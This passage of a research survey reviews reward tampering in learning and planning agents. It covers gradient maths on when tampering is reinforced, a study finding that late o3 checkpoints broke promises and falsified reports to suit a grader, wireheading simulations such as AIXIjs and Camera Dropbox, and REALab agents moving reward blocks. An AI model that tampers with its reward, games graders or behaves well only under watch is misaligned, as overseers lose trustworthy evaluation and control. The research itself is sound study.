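*Scheming AIs* (2023) considers agents that care only about reward within a single episode, the period over which training adds up the reward. Such an agent gains nothing by trying to seize the reward process if that would take at least six months and the episode is shorter. It may even gain by reporting other AIs that are planning a takeover, if people reward it for the information. Cohen is much more pessimistic about using AIs as guards, but he means guards that plan for the long term. A very advanced agent could offer them maximum reward forever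 in exchange for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse.

Short episodes offer less protection than they appear to if anyone can change the reward afterwards. *Scheming AIs* describes an agent that cares about a number stored in a database and about nobody ever editing it. Even long after its task ended, the agent would have a reason to gain and keep power to protect the entry. Developers who revise the rewards for past episodes could therefore lengthen an agent's time horizon without meaning to.

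## Does the argument apply to agents that learn by trial and error?

A planning agent is drawn to the long-shot gamble because it can predict a fake reward it has never received, but an agent that learns by trial and error makes no such prediction. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that wireheading was therefore never a likely result of reinforcement learning, unless someone can explain why training would teach an agent to care about reward.

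### What reward does to a learner

In Turner's example, a person trains a robot to put trash in a can and presses a button each time it succeeds. The button triggers an update, which strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as recognising trash and gripping it. According to Turner, even if the robot discovers that the button causes the updates, it still has no reason to press it. The robot has never acted out of a wish for updates, so no update has ever strengthened such a wish. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" makes people imagine a pleasure that the agent must want.

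High reward in training doesn't show what an agent cares about. A common reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and so for agents that aim at reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making this their main concern. But we can't conclude that the robot cares about trash, since getting the button pressed also accompanied every reward.

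Turner also argues that a capable trash-collecting robot would avoid the button, because it could foresee that pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and lead its future self to neglect the trash. This argument requires a robot that already has settled goals and can predict the effects of its own training. A cruder robot might hit the button by accident, as the rats did with their pedal, and the update would make it hit the button again. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it understands what the button does.

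He accepts that an agent like AIXI, which is built to maximise reward, would wirehead. In a 2023 note, he also limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly.

### The policy-gradient update

These methods store the policy as a set of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. After the agent takes an action a and receives a return R, the algorithm changes the parameters by

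Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy gave the action, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The baseline b is usually an average of recent returns, and α is a small step size. The update makes the action more likely if its return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. The formula uses only returns that the agent has received, so a huge reward for tampering has no effect until an attempt succeeds.

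Suppose in each episode an agent either works, for a reward of 1, or tries to tamper. Tampering gives a reward of 1,000,000 with a probability p of 1 in 10,000 and otherwise gives nothing, so its expected reward is 100. Tampering has a higher expected reward than working whenever p is above one in a million, so a planning agent that knew these numbers would tamper every time.

Let q be the learner's probability of tampering, and let θ be a single parameter, the logarithm of the odds q / (1 − q). The formula then becomes:

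- after tampering, Δθ = α (R − b)(1 − q)
- after working, Δθ = −α (R − b) q

Work always returns 1, so the baseline stays close to 1 and episodes in which the agent works barely change θ. A failed tampering attempt returns 0 and lowers θ by about α. The first success takes 1/p = 10,000 attempts on average, and each failure makes another attempt less likely. With α = 0.1 and an initial q of 1%, a hundred failures reduce q to about one in two million. That many failures take about 20 million episodes to occur, and the chance of even one success in a hundred attempts is only 1%. Training will therefore almost certainly eliminate tampering before the agent ever receives the large reward.

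If an early tampering attempt does succeed, the update is 0.1 × 999,999, or about 100,000. That moves q from under 1% to a value that a computer rounds to 1. Later failures can't undo the change, because the update after tampering contains the factor 1 − q, which is now effectively zero. The agent keeps tampering and fails 9,999 times out of 10,000, but its average reward is still 100, the same as that of the option the planning agent would have chosen. This result depends on having just one parameter. A neural network uses the same parameters for everything the agent does, so a step that large would more likely wreck all of its behaviour.

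### Learners that remember returns

A value learner keeps an estimate of the return from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose it averages all the returns it has seen, and explores in 10% of episodes by choosing at random between working and tampering. It then tries to tamper in 5% of all episodes and first succeeds after about 200,000 episodes. Its average for tampering jumps from 0 to about 100, which is the reward of a million divided by 10,000 attempts. Honest work still averages 1, so from then on the agent tampers whenever it isn't exploring, and further successes keep the average near 100. This learner has the same success threshold as the planning agent, but the large reward can't affect its choices until it has tampered successfully at least once.

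Many value learners instead move their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new return, which gives more weight to recent experience. With a fraction of 0.1, the first success raises the estimate for tampering to 100,000, and each failure then cuts it by a tenth. After 110 failures in a row the estimate is below 1, and the agent goes back to work until exploration happens to produce another success. Tampering is therefore brief in this kind of learner, though the same reward makes it permanent in one with a long memory.

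Turner considers value iteration, a method that needs a model of how states lead to one another. It keeps a value for every state and repeatedly passes each value back to the states that come before it. A huge reward on the far side of the world eventually raises the values of states near the agent, and the agent sets off towards the reward. Turner uses cocaine as the reward and observes that people's learning does not force them to cross the world for it. The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy assume conditions that the real world does not meet, and an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. In a small simulated world, an agent can try everything quickly and without harm, so the theorems predict an agent's behaviour better there.

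### How training removes the size of a reward

Engineers often rescale rewards before the agent learns from them. DeepMind's early agents for Atari video games, from 2013 onwards, clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1 so that the same settings would work for games with very different scores, but this meant the agent couldn't tell a large reward from a small one. In the example above, successful tampering would then yield 1, the same as an honest episode, so an attempt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success would be far worse than acting honestly. As with any ceiling on rewards, reliable tampering could still increase the agent's total reward. For example, an Atari agent that scores on one step in twenty would gain from a trick that scored on every step.

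Developers of language models often compare answers within a group instead. In an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the model produces G answers to the same prompt, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer, which takes the place of R − b in the update:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

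Suppose G − 1 answers get the same reward c, and one answer gets c + D because it tampered. The mean is c + D/G. The tampered answer is D(G − 1)/G above the mean, and each of the others is D/G below it. Averaging the squares of these distances gives a variance of D²(G − 1)/G², so the standard deviation is D√(G − 1)/G. Dividing the tampered answer's distance by the standard deviation gives

A = √(G − 1)

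The size of the fake reward, D, has cancelled out. In a group of 16, the advantage is √15, or about 3.9, whether the fake reward is 2 or 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1, gives 3.75.) No answer in a group of 16 can get a higher advantage, but a correct answer gets the same one when the other fifteen attempts are wrong.

Normalisation also changes how likely tampering must be to succeed before training reinforces it. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 tries to tamper, succeeds with probability p, and gets an enormous reward if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The other 15 answers are honest and get 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Success gives the tampering answer a normalised advantage of about 3.87, so on average the update reinforces tampering if 3.87p is larger than (1 − p) times the size of the negative advantage after a failure.

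| Correct answers among the 15 honest ones | Advantage after failed tampering | Success threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −3.87 | 50% |
| 8 | −1.00 | 21% |
| 1 | −0.26 | 6% |
| 0 | 0 | Any chance of success is enough |

The threshold now depends on how hard the task is. If honest answers always succeed, tampering has to work more than half the time before training favours it. If honest answers never succeed, a failed tampering attempt does no worse than an honest answer, and the first successful one gets the full 3.87.

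Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, gave a model direct control of its reward. Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, rated each of its own answers from 0 to 9, and GRPO, which compared answers in groups of 16, used the rating as the reward. A planning agent would rate everything 9. But GRPO updates a model using differences in reward within a group, so a group of all 9s provides nothing to learn from, and the ratings earned reward only for containing a valid number. Over 60 runs, the models drifted in very different directions. Their outputs included claims of human-like feelings, declarations of love for the universe and strings of hyphenated nonsense. In one run, the model learned to say that its own answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls the work a toy project, but the spread of results fits Turner's account, in which updates strengthen whatever happened to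 come before a high reward.

### Agents that already know what a grader is

The learners discussed so far had to discover tampering by chance. A language model starts with relevant knowledge, because before any reinforcement learning it learns to predict huge amounts of text, some of it about unit tests, graders and reward functions. It can reason about what a grader probably checks the first time it encounters one. In Turner's example of where this could lead, someone thinks "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" and then eats it. The reward strengthens that way of thinking, and over time the person may come to care about reward itself. He saw no more reason to expect an agent at the start of training to think about reward than about the colour of the walls. He also wrote that he had not yet tried to analyse training that starts from a pretrained language model, which is now the usual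 case.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for how a trait spreads in training even though the reward doesn't target it. Let s be a score for how strongly an output shows the trait, such as 1 if the model reasons about its grader and 0 if it does not. Let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the output's probability. The change in the average level of the trait is then

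ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive if outputs that show the trait tend to become more likely. The same covariance is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. In a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, Soubki and colleagues rewarded only the quality of the action. A trait that tended to occur in good actions still became more common, and one that tended to occur in bad actions became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not change, which expresses Turner's point about untried tampering mathematically.

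They also tested a real, though very small, language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In runs where the suggestion was right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Training had reinforced agreement with the user because it often accompanied correct answers. Training could reinforce reasoning about the grader in the same way if such reasoning tends to accompany high scores.

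The toy model stores a separate probability for each action, but a neural network uses the same parameters for many actions. An update that strengthens reasoning about graders in coding tasks can also strengthen it in tasks the model has never seen. That reasoning may lead to an action the model never took in training. So Turner's mechanism doesn't rule out tampering that a model has never tried, if the model has learned to work out what gets a high score and to act on the answer.

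### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this habit in OpenAI's o3. They define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, where a grader is whatever scores the model's output. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because it produces the same behavior as trying to do the job properly, as long as the grader rewards good work. The model's written reasoning is also incomplete evidence. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that on tests aimed at reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints (versions saved during training) reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to suit the grader in 39–42%.

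The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They wrote fake articles, papers and textbook passages and trained two copies of the same checkpoint on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, and that some other authority prefers ordinary for-loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers computed

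grader gap = (rate of comprehensions if the grader prefers them) − (rate if the grader prefers for-loops)

A single copy wouldn't have been enough. A model may use more list comprehensions simply because it has just read a lot about them, or because it infers that the user likes them too. Both copies read about the same features and the same authorities, so neither explanation easily accounts for a gap in the grader's favour.

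Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capability, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Its preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little, so it had not just become more obedient in general.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leaders at OpenAI who want honesty, while the other set swapped these preferences. With about 300 samples for each condition, the model broke its promise at these rates:

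| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was also the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who tested it only under that belief would have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy. A second evaluation, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

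The researchers checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. One was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a weaker cheater based on Kimi K2.5. The researchers also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On a set of short Python tasks, each model's largest gap was for the authority it had been trained to flatter.

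The late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour after reading documents, even though nobody had rewarded it for acting on the new belief. This matters for the dispute with Turner because a learner that only repeats previously rewarded behaviour couldn't do this. In this respect, late o3 resembles a planning agent.

Following a grader's wishes is much less extreme than tampering with the grader. The tests measured coding style, broken promises and falsified reports, and a model could score as a perfect reward-seeker on all of them without touching its reward channel. The documents also described what the grader prefers without offering the model larger or smaller rewards, so the results don't show whether a huge reward would tempt it to try something that will probably fail. The full paper's suggestion that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize the reward process is a prediction, not one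 of its findings.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, adds that a reward-seeker may behave well under supervision. For example, it may notice that it could cheat on a coding test, but solve the problem honestly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, expects such a model to misbehave once it predicts that the grader is absent or easy to fool. He cites the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a case where agents pursuing a high score did something that training had surely never rewarded.

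### Why varied training might produce reward-seekers

If training strengthens a habit of seeking reward, the choice of training tasks should affect how much reward-seeking appears. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

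Diverse training may favor reward-seeking over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose training includes 10,000 rewarded episodes. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced up to 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each local trick can be reinforced up to ten times, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in every episode. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training, as long as the training was diverse enough.

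However, trying to do what the user wants also works everywhere. Variety alone doesn't favor reward-seeking, because both strategies earn the same reward wherever graders reward good work. Reward-seeking earns more only where a grader can be fooled or rewards the wrong thing. Better graders could therefore reduce its advantage, but they would also make reward-seekers harder to distinguish from models that are trying to do what the user wants.

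*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports the only attempt to repeat the o3 study on an open model. It used Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So far, the evidence for the upward trend comes from one training run at OpenAI. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce reward-seeking, or the o3 result may depend on something particular to OpenAI's training.

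It is also unclear what goal o3 was pursuing. According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the right conclusion from its reasoning about reward was "we can't tell what it is", but people who first saw that reasoning often concluded that o3 cared only about its score in the current episode, and found this reassuring. Testing the model's honesty with questions is difficult because almost any interaction sets off long reasoning about the test's real purpose. If o3 cares only about its current score, then like the single-episode agents in *Scheming AIs*, it gains nothing from a slow takeover of its reward channel. If it seeks high scores to avoid retraining and protect some other goal, it may leave the channel alone as long as people can retrain it.

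## What did simulated planning agents do when they could rewrite their reward?

Planning agents in small simulated worlds tampered with their reward when tampering was certain to work and they looked far enough ahead to notice it. The best-known simulation offered a fake reward of about nine quadrillion. None of the simulations tested Holtman's claim that a huge reward can justify tampering even when it will probably fail.

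### AIXI in a browser

Most of this work starts from AIXI, the idealised agent behind Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it as a model of the best possible behaviour for an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI treats every computer program as a possible description of its environment. It discards the programs that contradict what it has observed and gives each of the others a weight of

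2^(−length of the program in bits)

A program of 100 bits gets 1,024 times the weight of a program of 110 bits. AIXI calculates every policy's return under this weighted mixture of programs and follows the policy with the highest expected return.

No computer can work through infinitely many programs, so *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) simplifies AIXI enough to run in a web browser. The agent moves around a grid, usually ten tiles by ten, with walls, empty tiles and a dispenser that gives reward only while the agent stands on it. Instead of every possible program, the standard agent considers one hypothesis for each tile where the dispenser could be. It knows the rest of the map from the start and updates the probability of each hypothesis as it explores.

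The agent chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates a sequence of moves, uses its model to predict their results, and adds up the rewards. It repeats this hundreds of times, returning more often to sequences that began well, and then makes the most promising first move. After each real move, it searches again. The planning horizon is the number of moves in each simulated sequence.

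Aslanides typically used a horizon of six moves and 600 simulated futures. The agent has five actions, including standing still, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sequences, and the search tries at most 4% of them. The search also wastes computation because it doesn't detect that a step left followed by a step right returns the agent to the same tile.

### The blue tile

The agent loses 1 point for each move and 5 for walking into a wall. The dispenser gives 100 points with a fixed probability, 75% in most of the thesis's experiments. An agent that found such a dispenser and stayed there would earn about 75 points a step.

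For the wireheading demo, Aslanides added a blue tile. Once the agent steps on it, the program replaces every later reward with 9,007,199,254,740,991, JavaScript's largest "safe" integer. (Above this number, JavaScript can't represent every whole number exactly.) Stepping on the tile represents the agent modifying its own sensors, though the agent doesn't edit any code.

At first the agent explored normally, looking for the dispenser. When the blue tile came within six moves, the agent stopped looking and went straight to the tile. Before that, it could not reach the tile in any future it simulated, so the fake reward had no effect on its choices.

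After the agent rewrote its reward, every action earned the same amount, so it had no reason to prefer one over another. Nothing in the grid could take the reward away. The demo therefore can't show whether a wireheaded planner would guard its reward, as Cohen argues a far-sighted one would.

The nine quadrillion reward was also far more than the agent needed. Stepping on the tile always worked, so a fake reward of 100 a step would have beaten the dispenser's average of 75. AIXI's theory usually keeps rewards between 0 and 1, but the demo's number reflects what JavaScript can store.

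The size of the reward may have helped the search, though. If only one of the 600 simulated futures reaches the tile and collects a single fake reward, that reward still raises the average by 15 trillion. A fake reward of 100 would raise it by about 0.17, which the penalty for moving could easily cancel out.

Aslanides averaged most of the thesis's experiments over 50 runs but illustrated wireheading with a single example and gave no success rate. Repeated runs matter because the search is random, so the same agent can behave quite differently from one run to the next. The demo also starts with an agent whose model already includes the tile and its effect, which a real agent's model might not.

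### Six routes to a higher reward

The original AIXI can't tamper with itself, because its actions change only the state of the world, and its sensors and memory lie outside that world. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) considered agents whose actions can also reach some of their own parts. They diagrammed what affects what and found six parts that such an agent could change. They covered four of these with the original blue tile demo and variants of it.

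| Part | How the agent could tamper with it | Effect of the blue tile |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Replace the number it receives | Every later reward is the largest safe integer |
| Reward function | Make every state earn the maximum | Every state earns the maximum |
| Observation | Replace what it sees | The agent seems to be surrounded by gold wherever it goes |
| Observation function | Change how the world produces observations | Every tile appears to contain gold |
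| Belief | Overwrite its stored belief about the world | No simulation |
| Belief update | Replace the rule that turns observations into beliefs | No simulation |

Gold stands for the observation that earns the most reward.

Changing one of these parts can benefit the agent only if the change has a causal path to its reward. If a cleaning robot's reward depends directly on how dirty the room is, covering its camera would change what it sees but not its reward, so a planner that maximises reward has no reason to do it. If the reward function instead uses the camera image and deducts points for visible dirt, the robot can avoid the deductions by covering the camera.

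A designer could try to prevent this by basing the reward on what the robot believes about the room. A robot that remembers covering its camera shouldn't conclude that the dirt is gone. But its reward now depends on its beliefs, and if it can write to the memory that holds them, it can store the belief that the room is clean. It could also replace the program that updates its beliefs with one that always concludes the room is clean. Majha and colleagues leave open whether a robot that updated its beliefs perfectly would have any reason to do this.

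Agents wireheaded in all four simulated set-ups, which used grids from 7 to 20 tiles wide. Those with a long enough planning horizon did so consistently, but those with limited computing power didn't always find the opportunity. The paper doesn't report how many runs this covers, how long the horizon had to be, or how often the weaker agents missed the opportunity.

Some agents missed the blue tile. Opposite corners of a 20-by-20 grid are 38 moves apart, so an agent that plans only six moves ahead may never come close enough to find it. Planning further ahead requires far more simulated futures, since there are about 244 million possible sequences of twelve moves. Aslanides found that, for this reason, a longer horizon did little to help an agent looking for an ordinary dispenser. It helped more with the blue tile, and the reason may be the size of the fake reward, at least in the original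 demo, where one simulated future that reached the tile was enough to reveal it.

The four simulations are less independent than they look, because in each one the agent's model predicts that stepping on a blue tile will lead to higher rewards, and the planner makes the same kind of calculation whichever part of the program the tile changes. A better test of the causal theory, which Majha and colleagues do not report, would put a tile that changes observations in a world where the reward doesn't depend on them. If the theory is right, the agent would have no reason to visit that tile.

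### A definition of vulnerability

Majha and colleagues also define an agent that is vulnerable to wireheading. They compare it with a "dualistic" agent, one that can affect the state of the world but none of its own parts. For an environment q, let Π_D(q) be the set of policies for the dualistic agent and Π_P(q) the set for an agent that can also affect its own parts. The second agent is

- wirehead-vulnerable if Π_D(q) ≠ Π_P(q)
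- strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets have no policy in common

The condition must hold in every "non-simple" environment, meaning one where neither set contains all possible policies. Informally, a vulnerable agent may sometimes wirehead, while a strongly vulnerable one always does.

The definition deals only with behaviour, so it can apply to agents of any design. But Majha and colleagues admit that it also counts some behaviour that designers would welcome as wireheading, such as an agent fixing a faulty reward function. They find it hard to see why an agent would do this without a person to correct it, and think it more likely that an agent would improve its own observation function, for example by recalibrating a blurry camera.

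The problem extends beyond these cases because the definition doesn't refer to reward. A robot that damages its own sensor and earns less reward as a result still meets the definition, because it has acted on one of its own parts. Everitt and colleagues avoid much of this problem by counting a change to the sensors as tampering only if it goes beyond what the designer intended.

The formal definition also leaves open which policies belong in the two sets. If they contain every policy the agent could follow, an agent with no reason to tamper still counts as vulnerable because it could tamper. If they contain only the policies the agent would choose, as the informal description suggests, the result depends on computing power. An agent that never notices the blue tile behaves like a dualistic agent, and it would become vulnerable only when someone lengthened its planning horizon. Majha and colleagues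 say they don't know how to reliably tell vulnerable agents from strongly vulnerable ones, so the definition is more useful for thinking about the problem than for testing agents.

### Tampering for a small reward

Other simulations show planners tampering for rewards much smaller than nine quadrillion. Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper included a small experimental test of wireheading, although Majha and colleagues later wrote that the AIXIjs demo was the only earlier one they knew of. Everitt and Hutter's agent chose one of 20 states and received one reward. Each state combined one of five conditions of the world with one of four filters on the reward. One filter left the reward unchanged, one reversed its sign, one always returned −3, and one always returned 3.

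Rewards could only range from −3 to 3, so tampering could not produce more reward than the best possible untampered state. The reward-maximising agent still always chose a state with the fourth filter, because that filter guaranteed the maximum and the agent was unsure how much reward the untampered states would give. This simulation has the same main weakness as the blue tile, since the agent could go to any state and the filter always worked.

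*MONA* (2025) describes a planner that had to do more to tamper. In a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, the agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The designers want it to push in only one of the two boxes, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first. The boxes then earn it an observed reward of 2 instead of 1. Their true reward is 0, because the intended score gives 1 for the first box and −1 for the second.

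The grid is small enough for value iteration, which computes the best plan exactly. The researchers varied the planning horizon from 1 step to the full 50 and added an approval score to the reward, so that even a short-sighted agent could tell which moves led towards the intended result. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval score, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, so the designers had to find one that was long enough for useful work but too short for tampering.

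*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduced the value-iteration version with the same settings. It also reports a 91.5% tampering rate, but that figure comes from a learning agent in the same grid.

Camera Dropbox also shows how tampering could be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to work and the reward isn't giant. In the simulation, blocking the camera always worked, but suppose it could fail, and that it takes 10 extra steps, plus another 5 to fetch the second box. If the block fails, the camera sees the first box and the agent has lost only 0.10. If it works, the agent gains 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. Tampering then has the higher expected reward whenever it works more than about 10.5% of the time.

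### What would happen at long odds?

No published simulation appears to have varied both the size of the fake reward and the chance that tampering succeeds. *MONA* varied how far ahead the agent planned. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) comes closer, but it tests language models. It varies how hard it is to cheat and how strongly the instructions stress winning, but neither change sets a numerical reward or a probability of success. The most extreme instructions tell the model that another model will replace it if it loses or plays too slowly.

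The AIXIjs numbers suggest roughly how an agent would treat a blue tile that works only some of the time. Honest work yields at most about 75 a step, and successful tampering yields about 9 × 10¹⁵. Even if a failed attempt left the agent with nothing, tampering would have the higher expected reward as long as its chance of success was above about 1 in 120 trillion. An exact planner would therefore choose a tile that worked one time in a trillion.

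A planner that relies on sampling would often behave differently, because it usually wouldn't see such a rare success. Suppose that all 600 simulated futures include an attempt to tamper. If tampering works 1% of the time, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 99.8%. At one in a thousand the chance is 45%, and at one in a million it is 0.06%. If no attempt succeeds, the planner assigns tampering no value and looks for the dispenser, but a single success makes tampering look vastly better than honest work. The agent would then be avoiding tampering only by luck in the sampling, and each new search would give it another chance to see a success. Over 200 moves near the tile it would simulate up to 120,000 futures, enough to make seeing a one-in-10,000 success almost certain.

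Robotics researchers know this weakness from the opposite case, where the rare event is a disaster. Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events*, note that rare events with large negative rewards can be very hard for methods such as Monte Carlo tree search. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the relative error in estimating a small probability p from m samples as approximately

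1 / √(mp)

With 600 samples and a probability of 1%, the error is about 41%. An accurate estimate needs far more than 1/p samples.

One remedy is importance sampling, in which the planner simulates a rare event more often than it would really happen, then corrects for this when averaging the results. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, found that it improved a planner's performance when critical events were rare. A robot car could use it to take better account of unlikely crashes. It would presumably also help a planner notice unlikely ways to tamper, if its designers or its own search treated a huge reward as a critical event.

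The thesis also reports a related result for agents that seek surprising observations instead of reward. The Shannon agent values an observation at the negative logarithm of its probability, which has no upper limit, while the Square agent's values are bounded. In one set of 50 runs, the Shannon agent explored 73% of the grid on average and the Square agent 87%. Aslanides suggests that the Shannon agent kept seeking less and less likely observations because its values were unbounded.

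That explanation is incomplete. An observation with a probability of 1% is worth 4.6 to the Shannon agent and adds only 0.046 to its expected value. At 0.01% the contribution falls to about 0.0009, so an exact planner would give such observations little weight. The tree search is a likelier cause because it needs the range of possible values to decide how much to explore, a difficulty Aslanides also points out. A fake reward differs because it can stay just as large when success becomes less likely, so the result is at most a hint that unbounded values can disrupt this kind of planner.

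A direct test would take little computing time. Aslanides reports that a 200-step run in a ten-by-ten grid takes around 10 seconds on a desktop computer. At that speed, testing every combination of ten sizes of fake reward and ten chances of success, with 50 runs each, would take about 14 hours. The code Aslanides published as *AIXIjs* already includes a function for repeating runs and saving the results. The experiment would also have to vary the number of simulated futures, because otherwise an agent that never sampled a successful attempt could look like one that sampled it and chose not to tamper.

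## What did learning agents do when their reward could be corrupted?

Learning agents tampered with their reward in simulations where they were likely to stumble on a way to do it. The best evidence comes from REALab, a 3D world in which the reward is the distance between two blocks that the agent can pick up. An agent trained on that reward ignored the apples it was supposed to collect and carried off the blocks. Agents trained on other kinds of feedback mostly kept collecting apples. In two earlier studies, which used much simpler games, learners faked their view of a tomato garden and a snake ate a "drug" that gave a high reward. The snake's behavior resembles addiction but involves no tampering.

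### Feedback that can go wrong

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, drop the usual assumption that the agent receives its reward exactly as the environment issues it. They also separate two jobs that the reward normally does at once, scoring the agent and teaching it. Whoever sets the task writes the true reward function, which serves only to score the agent. Whoever builds the agent chooses a feedback function δ, which can supply rewards, demonstrations or advice. Each time step then runs as follows:

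1. In state Sₜ, the agent takes an action Aₜ and submits a query Kₜ.
2. The feedback function answers with the true feedback, D = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ).
3. The world moves to a new state, Sₜ₊₁.
4. The agent receives the observed feedback, c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, D), where c is the corruption function.

For an ordinary reward learner, the query is the action it has just taken, and the feedback is the reward for that action. If nothing has disturbed the reward channel, c returns D unchanged. But c depends on the new state, which the agent's action helped bring about, so an action can distort the reward the agent receives for it.

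Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The user is part of the state, and the corruption is the gap between the preferences the user reports and those they would have had without the assistant's influence. If the assistant gets the user hooked on simple games, the ratings may rise even though the user is worse off.

No algorithm can learn under every possible corruption function. For example, if the corruption function c always returned the same number, the agent would receive no information about the task. Results about tampering therefore depend on which kinds of corruption a simulation allows.

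### A reward made of two blocks

REALab stores each piece of feedback in a register made of a base block and an offset block. The program writes a number by placing the offset block that far from the base block's original position, and reads it back by measuring the current distance between the two blocks.

Suppose the base block starts at position 0 and the true reward is 1. The program puts the offset block at position 1, and the agent reads 1. If the agent moves the offset block to position 50, it reads 50, but the program's next write puts the block back in the right place. If it instead moves the base block to position −50, the program keeps placing the offset block relative to 0, and every later reading is 50 too high. Moving the offset block therefore corrupts the reward for one step, while moving the base block corrupts it until the end of the episode. Kumar and colleagues chose this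 design because real feedback can go wrong in both ways. A user may give one false rating or come to want different things.

The blocks in REALab obey the same simulated physics as everything else in the world, so the agent can pick them up, throw them or push them with another object. Tampering therefore didn't need a special rule like the one Aslanides had to write for the blue tile in AIXIjs.

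The simulation measures the agent's success by its true return, calculated from the actual state of the world, which the agent can't falsify. It measures corruption separately, as the difference between the number written to a register and the number read from it. Neither measure is enough alone, because an agent with a poor return may have tampered or may never have learned to walk through a door, and an agent that corrupts its feedback may just have bumped into a block. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to tell active tampering from carelessness, and recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

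### The locked door

In a task called Unlock Door, small apples worth 1 point each lie around a large room. A large apple worth 10 points lies in a second room, behind a door that unlocks when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained several neural-network agents on this task. The paper mainly proposes a remedy, decoupled approval, but it also reports how baseline agents behave without one. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if any reading was off by more than 10, more than the large apple is worth. Most agents trained for about 100 million steps, and the ordinary reward learner trained for three times as many hours. Most results average two training runs, with 5,000 test episodes.

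| Agent | What it learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | True rewards, through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward learner | Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Imitation learner | Demonstrations, through a secure channel | 8% | 14.0 |
| Value-advice learner (policy gradient) | Advice read from the blocks | 18% | 13.4 |
| Value-advice learner (Q-learning) | Advice read from the blocks | 26% | 9.5 |

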